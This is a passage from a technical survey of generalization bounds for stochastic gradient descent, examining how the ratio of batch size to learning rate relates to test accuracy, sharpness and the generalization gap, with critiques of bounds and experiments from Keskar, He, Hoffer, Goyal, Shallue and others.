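He and colleagues assume that every minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇F, the gradient of the expected loss. This is true during the first pass over the data, when each minibatch is fresh. If it were true at every step, SGD would settle around the minimum of F, and Q would not depend on the training set. Its average gap over training sets would then be zero for every b and η, so the theorem, taken literally, describes training without overfitting. As He and Tao note in their review, a prior may depend on the data distribution as long as it does not depend on the sample, so we could also choose P = Q. The bound would then be 0.013 at 95% confidence, whatever the ratio of batch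 size to learning rate.

When SGD reuses its data, C is the covariance of only n gradients and has rank below n. For n = 50,000 and d = 1.7 million, at least 1.65 million directions receive no noise. If A and C commute, Σ has zero variance in those directions and the bound is infinite. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a little artificial Gaussian noise to the gradients, but the amount of added noise would then largely determine the bound.

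He and colleagues centre the prior P at the minimum ŵ, arguing that shifting the coordinates does not change the geometry of the loss. When data is reused, however, ŵ depends on the training set, and P must not, so P cannot be centred there. If P is centred at w₀ instead, the KL divergence with unit variance grows by ‖ŵ − w₀‖²/2. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a paper on training language models with human feedback, includes this term in its version of the bound.

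A distance of 45 between ŵ and w₀ adds about 1,000 nats, which is all that a gap of 0.1 allows. If w₀ is the starting point, the distance may also shrink as b/η rises, because SGD travels less far in the same number of epochs. For d = 1.7 million and a unit prior, the bound would still grow, because each doubling of b/η adds 589,000 nats through the variances, and the squared distance would have to fall by almost 1.2 million to offset that.

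### Bounds based on the distance between minima

The distance term suggests a better bound, because the prior may depend on b and η as long as we choose them before seeing the data. Take C = A again, so that Q has variance η/(2b) in every direction. Let the prior have its centre at the average minimum over all training sets, and let D² be the mean squared distance of ŵ from this average. The best prior variance is then η/(2b) + D²/d, and the mean KL divergence is (d/2) log(1 + 2(b/η)D²/d). Inserting it into the basic mutual-information bound gives

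E[gap] ≤ R √((d/n) log(1 + 2(b/η)D²/d)) ≤ RD √(2(b/η)/n)

Wang and Mao derived the first inequality in 2022. The bound increases with b/η for networks of any size, and its final expression does not contain d. For R = 1/2 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.028D when b/η is 80 and 0.57D when b/η is 32,000. At the higher ratio, it is below 1 only if minima from different training sets typically lie within about 1.8 of their average.

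They also compare a run with one that leaves out a single training example. If this moves the minimum by a root-mean-square distance D₁, the KL divergence between the two Gaussians is (b/η)D₁² on average. For a loss between 0 and M, they obtain

E[gap] ≤ MD₁ √(b/(2η))

This is a stability bound without a Lipschitz constant. With M = 1 and D₁ = 0.004, the distance in the earlier strongly convex example, the bound is 0.025 at a ratio of 80 and 0.51 at a ratio of 32,000. Uniform stability gave 0.004 at both ratios. The information bound is larger because KL divergence measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, and the same small shift is easier to detect when there is less noise.

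Like He and colleagues, Wang and Mao assume a quadratic loss and a stationary state. They also require the step size to be small compared with 2/a, where a is the curvature in the sharpest direction. In their experiments, training easily met this condition only after they lowered the learning rate.

They also derived a bound that assumes Gaussian noise but not a stationary state. It adds up the information from each step, as for SGLD. The learning rate cancels because it multiplies both the gradient and its noise. The batch size also cancels when b is much smaller than n, leaving a term in each step that compares the gradient covariance on new data with that on the training set. If this term averages q, the bound is R√(qT/n). The rise with b/η therefore comes from the width of the stationary distribution, and Gaussian minibatch noise alone does not produce it.

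| Bound | Order | Larger b, fixed steps T | Larger b, fixed epochs K |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, large d | √((d/n) log(b/η)) | Rises like √(log b) | Rises like √(log b) |
| Wang and Mao, distance between minima | RD√((b/η)/n) | Rises like √b | Rises like √b |
| Wang and Mao, one example left out | MD₁√(b/η) | Rises like √b | Rises like √b |
| Wang and Mao, sum over steps | R√(qT/n) | No change | Falls like 1/√b |

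The table treats D, D₁ and q as fixed, but in networks they may change with b and η. The sum over steps also requires C to be invertible, which is impossible when d exceeds n. Wang and Mao suggest restricting the analysis to a lower-dimensional subspace.

Their experiments varied the number of training examples but did not compare the bounds across batch sizes or learning rates. The bound based on distance grew with the number of examples, but the measured generalization gap did not. A version that uses the measured Hessian and noise covariance followed the gap better, but its printed formula moves a factor of 2/η out of a logarithm. If all training sets led to the same minimum, this formula would require the square root of a negative number, so its agreement with the gap is weak evidence.

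### What noise does to the gap around one minimum

For a quadratic loss, we can calculate the gap itself. Let A′ be the Hessian of the expected loss and A that of the training loss. Averaging over the stationary Gaussian gives

gap of Q = gap at ŵ + ½ tr((A′ − A)Σ)

If the two Hessians are equal, noise has no effect on the gap. For example, the expected gap does not depend on b or η in the earlier problem of estimating a mean. But the bounds of He and colleagues and of Wang and Mao still grow without limit as b/η rises.

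If the loss is sharper on new data than on the training set, the second term is positive and proportional to η/b. The gap then falls as b/η rises, whereas both bounds increase. Peng and colleagues found this difference in sharpness for ResNet-18.

Noise also adds ½ tr(A′Σ) to the expected loss on new data, which is positive whenever that loss curves upwards. Minibatch noise around a single minimum can therefore only make a model worse. If it helps real networks, it must do so by changing which minimum SGD reaches. Both bounds take that minimum as given. Smith and Le propose that minibatch noise influences where the parameters end up, and they judge minima by their Bayesian evidence, which penalizes sharp ones.

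A bound can cover many minima at once if the noise is equally strong in every direction. For scale-invariant networks with weights of fixed length, Sadrtdinov and colleagues then obtain a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−F_S(w)/τ), where the temperature τ is proportional to η/b. Taking the uniform distribution over all directions of the weights as the prior, Jensen's inequality gives

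KL(Q‖P) ≤ (F_S(P) − F_S(Q))/τ

The resulting PAC-Bayes bound is of order √((b/η)/n) and does not depend on d. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) also relates generalization to temperature.

The difficulty is the same as for SGLD, where the noise adds about τ/2 to the training loss for each curved direction. A network that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so limiting the divergence to 1,000 nats requires τ of about 0.0023. At that τ, 1.7 million curved directions would raise the training loss by about 2,000, and the increase would stay below 0.1 only with about 87 curved directions or fewer. Real minibatch noise also differs greatly between directions.

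### A bound from correlated noise

In *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do not use a stationary distribution. They found that gradient noise is correlated across steps, so they replaced Brownian motion with fractional Brownian motion. The Hurst exponent H of this process lies between 0 and 1. Successive changes are independent at H = 1/2, tend to reverse each other below 1/2, and tend to continue in the same direction above 1/2.

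A smaller H makes the path more ragged and raises its fractal dimension, which describes how fast the number of small balls needed to cover the path grows as the balls shrink. For a Lipschitz loss in [0,1], they bound the gap by

(12Δ/n) √(2 dim) (√q + 1/√q) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), with q = log(c√n L/Δ)

Here dim is the fractal dimension and c is an unspecified constant of at least 1. Δ is the greatest distance between the loss vectors of any two models that SGD can reach, where a model's loss vector lists its losses on the n training examples.

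If all coordinates have the same exponent H, and there are enough of them, the dimension is 1/H. Independent noise would therefore give a dimension of 2 for every b and η, so their ratio can affect the dimension only through correlations in the noise. When the exponents differ, the few smallest determine the dimension. For ResNet-20 on parts of CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension fell from about 3.1 to 2.7 as the number of training examples per class rose from 1,000 to 4,000.

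Tan and colleagues varied η from 0.02 to 0.1 and b from 64 to 1,024, which gives ratios from 640 to 51,200. They stopped each run at 99.5% training accuracy, so the number of epochs and steps could differ between runs. The computed bound rose with b/η, both with a constant learning rate and with one that decayed to zero. Part of this rise may come from their estimate of L, which is √b times the largest minibatch gradient norm. This estimate is reasonable when noise dominates the gradient, but otherwise the √b factor makes it grow with b.

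The computed bounds are also close to the measured gaps in cross-entropy loss. On ImageNet, the bound was 0.33 for ResNet-18, compared with a largest measured gap of 0.25, and 0.6 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.5. Both experiments used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, instead of SGD.

However, these numbers are estimates, not guarantees, mainly because the calculation sets c = 1. The theorem covers every model that SGD can reach from any training set of size n, including sets with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit such labels, so for almost any random half of the training examples, SGD can reach a model that gets exactly that half wrong. The Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of the reachable models can match random signs, is then about 1/2 for a loss capped at 1. The first term of the bound is at least twice this complexity,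 so it is at least about 1. With a dimension of 2.7 and n = 50,000, this means the product cL must be at least about e⁶². With a valid c, the bound is therefore vacuous for any network that can fit arbitrary labels.

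## Experiments on test accuracy and the ratio of batch size to learning rate

The search for bounds that rise with b/η began with experiments on deep networks, most of them from 2016 to 2020. These experiments usually measured test accuracy, not the generalization gap. If every network fits its training set perfectly, either measure determines the other, because the gap in classification error then equals the test error. Otherwise, test accuracy can rise even as the gap widens.

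### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2016) compared two batch sizes on six networks. The small batch had 256 examples, and the large batch had 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT, a speech recognition dataset. The experiments used the Adam optimizer, and large-batch results were similar with SGD. Each network trained until its loss stopped improving, so the number of epochs and the number of steps could both differ between the two batch sizes.

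The table shows averages over five runs. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Gap, small batch | Gap, large batch | Increase in sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 167-fold |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 36.0 | 38.9 | 223-fold |
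| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 19.9 | 22.4 | 25-fold |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 10.8 | 12.7 | 107-fold |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 50.0 | 53.4 | 9-fold |
| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 36.0 | 41.8 | 33-fold |

Large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Keskar and colleagues call this loss the "generalization gap", but the term usually means the difference between training and test accuracy, which also grew for all six networks. For the network trained on TIMIT, training accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so about a third of the lost test accuracy came from a worse fit to the training data. For the other five networks, training accuracy changed by less than half a point, and a worse fit explains almost none of the loss.

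In runs of 100 epochs, test accuracy dropped sharply only when the batch size exceeded a threshold, which was about 500 examples for the AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-10 and about 15,000 for the TIMIT network.

The sharpness measure was the largest increase in training loss found within a small box around the trained parameters, divided by one plus the loss at the centre. Within the box, each parameter w could move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). By this measure, large-batch solutions were 9 to 223 times sharper than small-batch ones. The loss rose steeply in only around 5% of directions and was fairly flat in the rest.

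Their explanation is that minibatch noise pushes SGD out of the basins around sharp minima, and that large batches have too little noise to do this. Two observations fit this explanation. Small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times further from their starting point than large-batch runs. They also trained with b = 256, saved the parameters after every epoch, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Large-batch runs that started from the first few epochs did not benefit, but those that started after enough small-batch epochs found flatter solutions with better test accuracy.

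A sharp solution can be at least as accurate as a flat one, so these results don't show that sharpness causes the loss of accuracy. When shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images were added, the VGG-type network on CIFAR-100 reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones. The large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 271, compared with 13 for the small-batch solution without extra images.

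The main comparison used only two batch sizes, so the experiment also could not separate the effect of b from that of b/η. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) raised the separate question of whether large batches just need more training.

### Varying the ratio

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, varied the learning rate as well. They trained four-layer networks for 300 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The learning rate ranged from 0.005 to 0.1 and the batch size from 25 to 1,000, so b/η could range from 250 to 200,000. They kept only networks with a training accuracy of about 100% and measured their validation accuracy and two forms of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and its overall norm. As b/η rose, the minima became sharper and validation accuracy fell. Since all the networks fitted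 the training set, lower validation accuracy also means a larger gap between training and validation accuracy.

They found the same trend on MNIST after replacing 25% or 50% of the training labels with random ones. They compared networks only once each had memorized at least 99.9% of the random labels. Networks trained with a low b/η still did better on validation data, so delaying memorization was not the only way noise helped. The correlation between η/b and the norm of the Hessian was −0.58, which leaves much of the variation in sharpness unexplained.

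In other experiments they changed b and η together. The image network VGG-11 learned CIFAR-10 at nearly the same pace with b = 128 and η = 0.001 as with b = 640 and η = 0.005. Varying the learning rate in cycles during training also had nearly the same effect as varying the batch size in cycles. Both gave a test accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 88.2% for constant settings. When they started from b = 50 and η = 0.1 and multiplied both by the same factor, performance stayed the same only up to a certain factor, which was lower for a smaller training set.

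Their theory addresses the possibility left open by the diffusion bounds, that noise changes which minimum SGD reaches. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every direction and SGD runs long enough to reach equilibrium. For two minima A and B with training losses L_A and L_B and Hessians H_A and H_B, the ratio of the probabilities of ending near each is approximately

P(A)/P(B) = √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp(2b(L_B − L_A)/(ησ²))

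The published exponent is a quarter of this size, which does not affect the argument. The square root favours the flatter minimum, while the exponential favours the one with lower loss. Lowering b/η weakens the exponential, so flatness matters more. However, if both minima have zero training loss, the exponential is 1 and b/η does not affect the choice between them. The formula can therefore explain a benefit of noise only where the flatter minimum has the higher loss. It also requires exponentially long training and assumes equal noise in all directions, whereas real minibatch noise differs greatly between directions.

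Jastrzębski and colleagues also derived a link between b/η and sharpness without assuming equal noise in every direction. Around a single minimum, minibatch noise raises the average training loss by (η/4b) tr C, where C is the covariance of single-example gradients. They assume C equals the Hessian H, so the increase becomes (η/4b) tr H. Among networks with the same training loss, those with a lower b/η must then have a smaller Hessian trace.

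Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, tested this assumption on ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 125 epochs. They combined batch sizes of 100, 200 and 500 with initial learning rates of 0.08, 0.2 and 0.5, and measured accuracy and the traces of C and H. Runs with the same b/η had closely matching accuracy curves, in agreement with Jastrzębski and colleagues. But the trace of H was between 2.4 and 11.8 times the trace of C. Luo and Wang conclude that the Hessian is a fourth factor, separate from b, η and C.

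Their results also cast doubt on a simple link between the ratio and flatness. Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between b/η and the Hessian trace is only about −0.1. At b = 100, raising the learning rate from 0.08 to 0.5 increased the trace from 22 million to 46 million, so the minimum became sharper as b/η fell. Two settings with the same ratio, b/η = 1,000, had traces of 34 million and 54 million.

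The traces of C and H should be read with some caution, because numerical details may account for part of the mismatch between them. Luo and Wang used the KL divergence between labels and predictions as the loss, but they report that the traces roughly agreed when they used the log loss. The two losses are mathematically the same when each label names a single class.

### A grid of 1,600 networks

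In 2019, He et al. tested the ratio on a much larger scale, in the same paper as their PAC-Bayes bound. They trained ResNet-110 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 20 batch sizes from 16 to 320 and 20 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.20. For each pairing of architecture and dataset, they trained one network with each of the 400 combinations of batch size and learning rate. Every run lasted 200 epochs, with a constant batch size and learning rate and no momentum.

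The experiments measured the rank correlation between test accuracy and the ratio of batch size to learning rate, b/η. This correlation depends only on how the networks rank on each quantity. It is −1 if a higher ratio always goes with lower accuracy, and 0 if the rankings show no overall upward or downward trend.

| Network and data | Rank correlation of b/η with test accuracy | Correlation of η with accuracy at b = 16 | At b = 32 | At b = 320 |
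|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | −0.97 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | −0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | −0.94 | −0.80 | −0.14 | 1.00 |

The correlations are high, and the separate effects of b and η mostly agree with them. At a fixed learning rate, accuracy fell as the batch size increased in all 80 comparisons, and the trend was statistically significant in 79.

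The exceptions occur mostly at low ratios. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, a larger learning rate lowered accuracy at b = 16 and had no clear effect at b = 32 or b = 48. The negative correlation between batch size and accuracy also weakened as the learning rate rose, from −0.99 at η = 0.01 to −0.57 at η = 0.20. This pattern would fit a peak in accuracy at a ratio of about 400, which corresponds to a learning rate of 0.04 at b = 16, 0.08 at b = 32 and 0.12 at b = 48.

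A rank correlation over the whole grid can be strongly negative despite such a peak. Of the 400 combinations, 120 have a ratio below 1,000. If these 120 networks were the most accurate, but accuracy among them rose with b/η instead of falling, the overall correlation would still be about −0.95. A value between −0.94 and −0.98 therefore shows that networks with high ratios were less accurate, but not that lowering the ratio always improves accuracy.

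The choice of test score may also have favoured low ratios. He and colleagues took the highest test accuracy from any of the 200 epochs. With constant settings, a noisier run's accuracy usually fluctuates more between epochs, so its highest accuracy is likely to be further above its typical accuracy. Using the test set to choose the epoch also makes every score somewhat too high.

A more serious limitation is that all networks were trained for the same number of epochs. This makes the summed step size ηT inversely proportional to b/η, so ordering the networks by b/η reverses their order by ηT. Test accuracy therefore has a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with ηT, and the data do not favor the explanation that noise helps over the explanation that SGD needs to travel far enough.

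He and colleagues use test accuracy to measure generalization because they report that the training error was close to zero in almost every run. This works for the final networks, but they did not report the generalization gap at the epoch with the best test score. The experiment also does not support the size of their bound, which is vacuous for these networks, because any formula that rises with b/η would have the same rank correlation with accuracy.

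Direct measurements of the gap have given conflicting results. A larger learning rate was associated with a smaller gap in the ResNet-18 experiments of Peng and colleagues, but a larger one in those of Hardt and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from how well the networks fitted their training data, because only Peng and colleagues excluded runs with low training accuracy.

### A partial reproduction

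In *Reproducing Analysis on Batch Size and Learning Rate for Model Generalization*, Elgharabawy, Li and Zhang, three students at McGill University, tried to reproduce the results of He and colleagues for a challenge linked to the NeurIPS conference. They could not train 1,600 networks, so for most comparisons they varied the batch size at η = 0.01 and the learning rate at b = 64, with about ten values of each. They also recorded the best test accuracy over all epochs.

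For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as the batch size rose, with a rank correlation of −0.99. The learning rate had no clear effect on accuracy on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.06. Results for a small custom convolutional network agreed better with those of He and colleagues. Without momentum, its accuracy rose with the learning rate and tended to fall as the batch size increased, but with momentum it hardly changed across the settings.

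ResNet-50 behaved differently. Its accuracy peaked near b/η = 5,000 on both datasets and fell at lower ratios. A peak there explains why the separate correlations on CIFAR-10 seem to contradict each other:

- At η = 0.1, batch sizes from 16 to 320 give ratios from 160 to 3,200, all below the peak. Accuracy rose with the batch size, with a correlation of 0.92.
- At η = 0.01, the same batch sizes give ratios from 1,600 to 32,000, mostly above the peak. The correlation was −0.6.
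- At b = 64, learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2 give ratios from 320 to 6,400, mostly below the peak. Accuracy fell as the learning rate rose, with a correlation of −0.91.

Elgharabawy and colleagues suggest that a network with too low a ratio cannot converge within 200 epochs. Another possible reason is that their ResNet-50 started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Large, noisy steps can destroy what a pretrained network has learned, so its best ratio may be higher than that of a randomly initialized network. Their Xception network also started from ImageNet weights, and its accuracy varied only slightly with the ratio.

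The evidence is weak for other reasons too. The p-value for the correlation of −0.6 corresponds to a sample of six networks. The effect of the learning rate on ResNet-50 is 0.115 in the text but −0.905 in the table. The value 0.115 also appears, with the same p-value, for VGG-19 and Xception, so some of these entries are probably copying errors. The abstract states the same conclusion as He and colleagues, but the closing section describes only a partial reproduction.

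### An optimum that depends on the network

Other experiments also suggest that test accuracy peaks at some ratio instead of rising or falling steadily. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that the batch size b with the best test accuracy at a fixed learning rate η is proportional to ηn, where n is the number of training examples. The best ratio b/η is therefore proportional to n, so a ratio that works well on 50,000 images would be too low for 500,000 similar ones.

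Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, studied how this optimum changes with network width. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a constant learning rate and momentum of 0.9. For each setting, they trained 20 networks and averaged the final test accuracy of those that trained successfully. They did not measure the gap or sharpness.

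The training budget reduced the risk of undertraining. Every run in the batch-size experiments had to meet both a minimum number of epochs and a minimum number of steps, for example 120 epochs and 80,000 steps on MNIST. Runs with a learning rate below a reference value took proportionally more steps, so that ηT did not fall. The parameters in low-noise runs could therefore move about as far as those in the reference run.

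Test accuracy still peaked as η/b increased, often rising slowly to the optimum and then falling rapidly. Park and colleagues located the optimum once by varying b at a fixed η and once by varying η at a fixed b, and both methods gave nearly the same best noise scale and accuracy. In a further test on MNIST with nine batch sizes and several learning rates, the accuracy of a network with three hidden layers depended only on η/b.

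The best ratio also depends on the size of the weights, because the same step changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Park and colleagues therefore divide the noise scale by the square of the typical initial weight. In networks without batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals using the current minibatch, the best normalized noise scale was proportional to the network's width.

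What this means for b/η depends on how the network stores its weights:

- In the standard form, wider layers start with smaller weights. The best b/η then stays the same at every width.
- In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) form, the initial weights have the same size at every width, and the network scales down each layer's output instead. The best b/η then falls in inverse proportion to the width.

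The value of b/η can differ greatly between the NTK and standard parameterizations. One of the NTK settings for a network of width 512 was η = 10 and b = 16, a ratio of 1.6. For the hidden layers, taking the same steps in the standard parameterization requires a learning rate of about 0.02, which gives a ratio of about 800. Comparing b/η between experiments therefore makes sense only if the networks use similar parameterizations.

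Wider networks also reached higher test accuracy, mainly because they tolerated more noise. When the normalized noise scale was the same and below the optimum, networks of different widths performed about equally well. The bound of He and colleagues fits neither result, because it grows with the number of parameters and, when gradient covariance and curvature are equal, has its minimum near b/η = 0.5 regardless of width.

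With batch normalization, residual networks still approximately followed the pattern, but convolutional networks did not. Park and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for the effect of width or the benefit of noise.

The trade-off in the convex bounds does not explain this optimum either. The bound of Lei, Sun and Liu is smallest when b/η is proportional to the number of epochs, so at a fixed batch size, the learning rate that minimizes it falls by a factor of 128 when the number of epochs grows by a factor of 128. Smith and colleagues found in 2020 that, for a residual network on CIFAR-10 with b = 64, the same increase in epochs only halved the learning rate with the best test accuracy, while the learning rate with the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16.

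### Flatness and accuracy in 2026

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested ratios of batch size to learning rate both above and below the optimum. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and a fully connected network on MNIST for 20. They recorded test accuracy and sharpness but not the generalization gap.

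They wanted a measure of sharpness that avoids a known problem with the Hessian. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but can greatly change the Hessian trace. Their Riemannian sharpness is tr(G⁻¹H), where the Fisher information matrix G describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each change in the parameters. Rescaling the weights changes G and H in ways that cancel, but the cancellation is exact only for the full matrix G. They used estimates of its diagonal, which reduce the problem without removing it.

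The experiments varied the batch size b at a learning rate of η = 0.01 with three random seeds, and varied η at b = 128 with one seed. When the CIFAR-10 results are sorted by b/η, test accuracy has a single peak.

| b | η | b/η | Test accuracy | Riemannian sharpness | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 1,280 | 60.9% | 95,000 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 2,560 | 74.8% | 149,000 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 3,200 | 77.3% | 128,000 | 3 |
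| 128 | 0.01 | 12,800 | 80.7% | 386,000 | 1 |
| 512 | 0.01 | 51,200 | 76.6% | 803,000 | 3 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 128,000 | 71.7% | 1,176,000 | 1 |

The setting with the highest accuracy averaged 80.3% over three seeds. The rank correlation between b/η and accuracy in the table is about +0.3, whereas He and colleagues found values near −1. On MNIST, accuracy was highest at lower ratios, reaching 98.5% at both 2,560 and 3,200. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have training sets of similar size, so Smith and Le's rule does not explain this difference.

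Sharpness mostly rose with b/η on CIFAR-10, as Jastrzębski and colleagues had found, but it did not predict accuracy. The flattest network in the table is the least accurate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to steps so large that training became unstable, and argue that sharpness is informative only for networks that have converged. They also report that the training loss at b = 512 did not reach zero. Incomplete training may have lowered accuracy at both ends of the table, for different reasons.

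Their PAC-Bayes bound does not resolve the conflict between flatness and accuracy. They describe it as increasing with Riemannian sharpness, but the printed formula has sharpness in the denominator, so sharper minima get a smaller bound when the other quantities are fixed. Since sharpness mostly rose with b/η in their CIFAR-10 experiments, the printed bound would tend to fall as the ratio rises, like the simplest stability and mutual-information bounds.

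## Separating the ratio from training length, tuning and step size

The 1,600-network experiment could not show whether networks with a high b/η did worse because of weak noise or because of a small summed step size ηT, since raising b/η reduces both when the number of epochs K is fixed. If b and η stay constant during training and the training set is given, the only way to separate the two effects is to change K.

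A learning rate that suits a small batch is often too low for a large one, so comparing batch sizes at a single learning rate favours the batch size the rate was tuned for.

### Giving large batches as many steps

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry compared batches of 4,096 examples with batches of 128, or 256 for one network. They then made three changes to the large-batch runs:

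- They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, a factor of 5.7 for most networks. The noise in a single step has covariance η²C/b, so this keeps it the same.
- They computed the statistics for batch normalization over groups of 128 examples inside each large batch, which they call ghost batch normalization.
- They trained for 32 times as many epochs (16 for the network with b = 256), so that every run took the same number of steps.

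The table gives validation accuracy in percent. Each of the last three columns adds one change to the column before it.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher η | Ghost batches | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.3 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
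| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

When trained for the same number of steps, the large batch matched or beat the small one on five networks and came within 0.2 points on the sixth. For most networks, the ratio b/η was still 5.7 times as high as in the small-batch run, so a network can reach good accuracy at a high ratio if it trains long enough. But the summed step size was also 5.7 times as large, and the longer path may have offset a harmful effect of the high ratio.

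Hoffer and colleagues explain the result by how far the parameters move from their starting point. At every batch size, this distance grew like the logarithm of the number of steps, much more slowly than the square-root growth of a free random walk. If flat minima lie far from the start, reaching them takes many steps at a high learning rate. They also found that continuing at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after validation error had levelled off. This may be why the large-batch runs of Keskar and colleagues did worse even though training continued until the loss stopped improving.

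### Raising the learning rate with the batch size

Training for the same number of steps takes more computation with larger batches. The linear scaling rule instead keeps the number of epochs fixed and multiplies η by k when b grows by a factor of k. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, justify the rule by comparing k small-batch steps with one large-batch step on the same examples. If the gradients hardly change over the k steps, one step with learning rate kη ends in almost the same place.

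They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The table gives the summed step size relative to the first row, ignoring a short warmup period.

| b | η | b/η | Relative ηT | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 2,560 | 1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | 81,920 | 0.03 | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | 14,500 | 0.18 | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 1.6 | 5,120 | 0.5 | 24.27% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 2,560 | 1 | 23.74% |
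| 8,192 | 6.4 | 1,280 | 2 | 24.05% |

Leaving η at 0.1 raised the error by 18 percentage points, and linear scaling removed almost all of the increase. The best ratio was 2,560 at both batch sizes. However, linear scaling at fixed K restores both the noise scale and the summed step size, so its success doesn't favor either one as the explanation.

Gradients change quickly at the start of training, so Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. Without this warmup, validation error was higher, at 24.84%. Training error was also about 2.1 points higher, so the network had fitted its training data less well, with no sign of extra overfitting.

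Linear scaling worked up to a batch size of about 8,000. Beyond that, validation error rose. Training error was also visibly worse from about 16,000 upwards, and training diverged above about 65,000. The limit is much lower for some networks. According to *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017), AlexNet lost about 1% accuracy at a batch size of about 1,000, and training diverged above 2,000 at the larger learning rates. Scaling worked much better for networks with batch normalization.

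### Retuning at every batch size

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) tuned the learning rate, momentum and any decay schedule separately for each batch size, usually with 100 trials, instead of relying on a scaling rule. The study covers 168,160 training runs on seven image and text datasets. Its main measurement is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen validation error.

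Every combination of network, data and optimizer showed the same pattern. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps. The savings then shrank until a larger batch saved nothing. The first phase ended at a batch size between 16 and 8,192, depending on the problem, and the largest useful batch size was between about 500 and 65,000. Momentum can extend the first phase considerably. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, that phase ended at a batch size of 16 with plain SGD but at 256 with Nesterov momentum.

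The best learning rate usually rose with the batch size, but it sometimes fell, and it did not consistently follow a linear or square-root rule. Using such a rule to set η far from the batch size where it was tuned can make large batches look worse than they are. Shallue and colleagues suspect that Keskar and colleagues computed batch-normalization statistics over the whole batch, which would have put their large batches at a further disadvantage.

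The choice of training budget explains much of the remaining disagreement. Small batches reached lower validation error when the number of epochs was fixed, because they took more steps, while large batches did better when the number of steps was fixed, because they processed more examples. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where training could continue until accuracy nearly stopped improving, the differences between batch sizes were too small to distinguish from chance. Reaching that point took millions of steps for small batches and thousands of epochs for large ones.

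Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches necessarily reduce model quality. But their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet point to a benefit from noise. Above a batch size of about 16,000, the network reached the target error of 25% only with label smoothing, which trains it towards slightly less certain labels. Label smoothing reduced overfitting and lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes, but had no visible effect on the error at small ones. They had first tried a stronger weight penalty and Gaussian gradient noise, without success.

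### Equal steps and a better fit, but lower test accuracy

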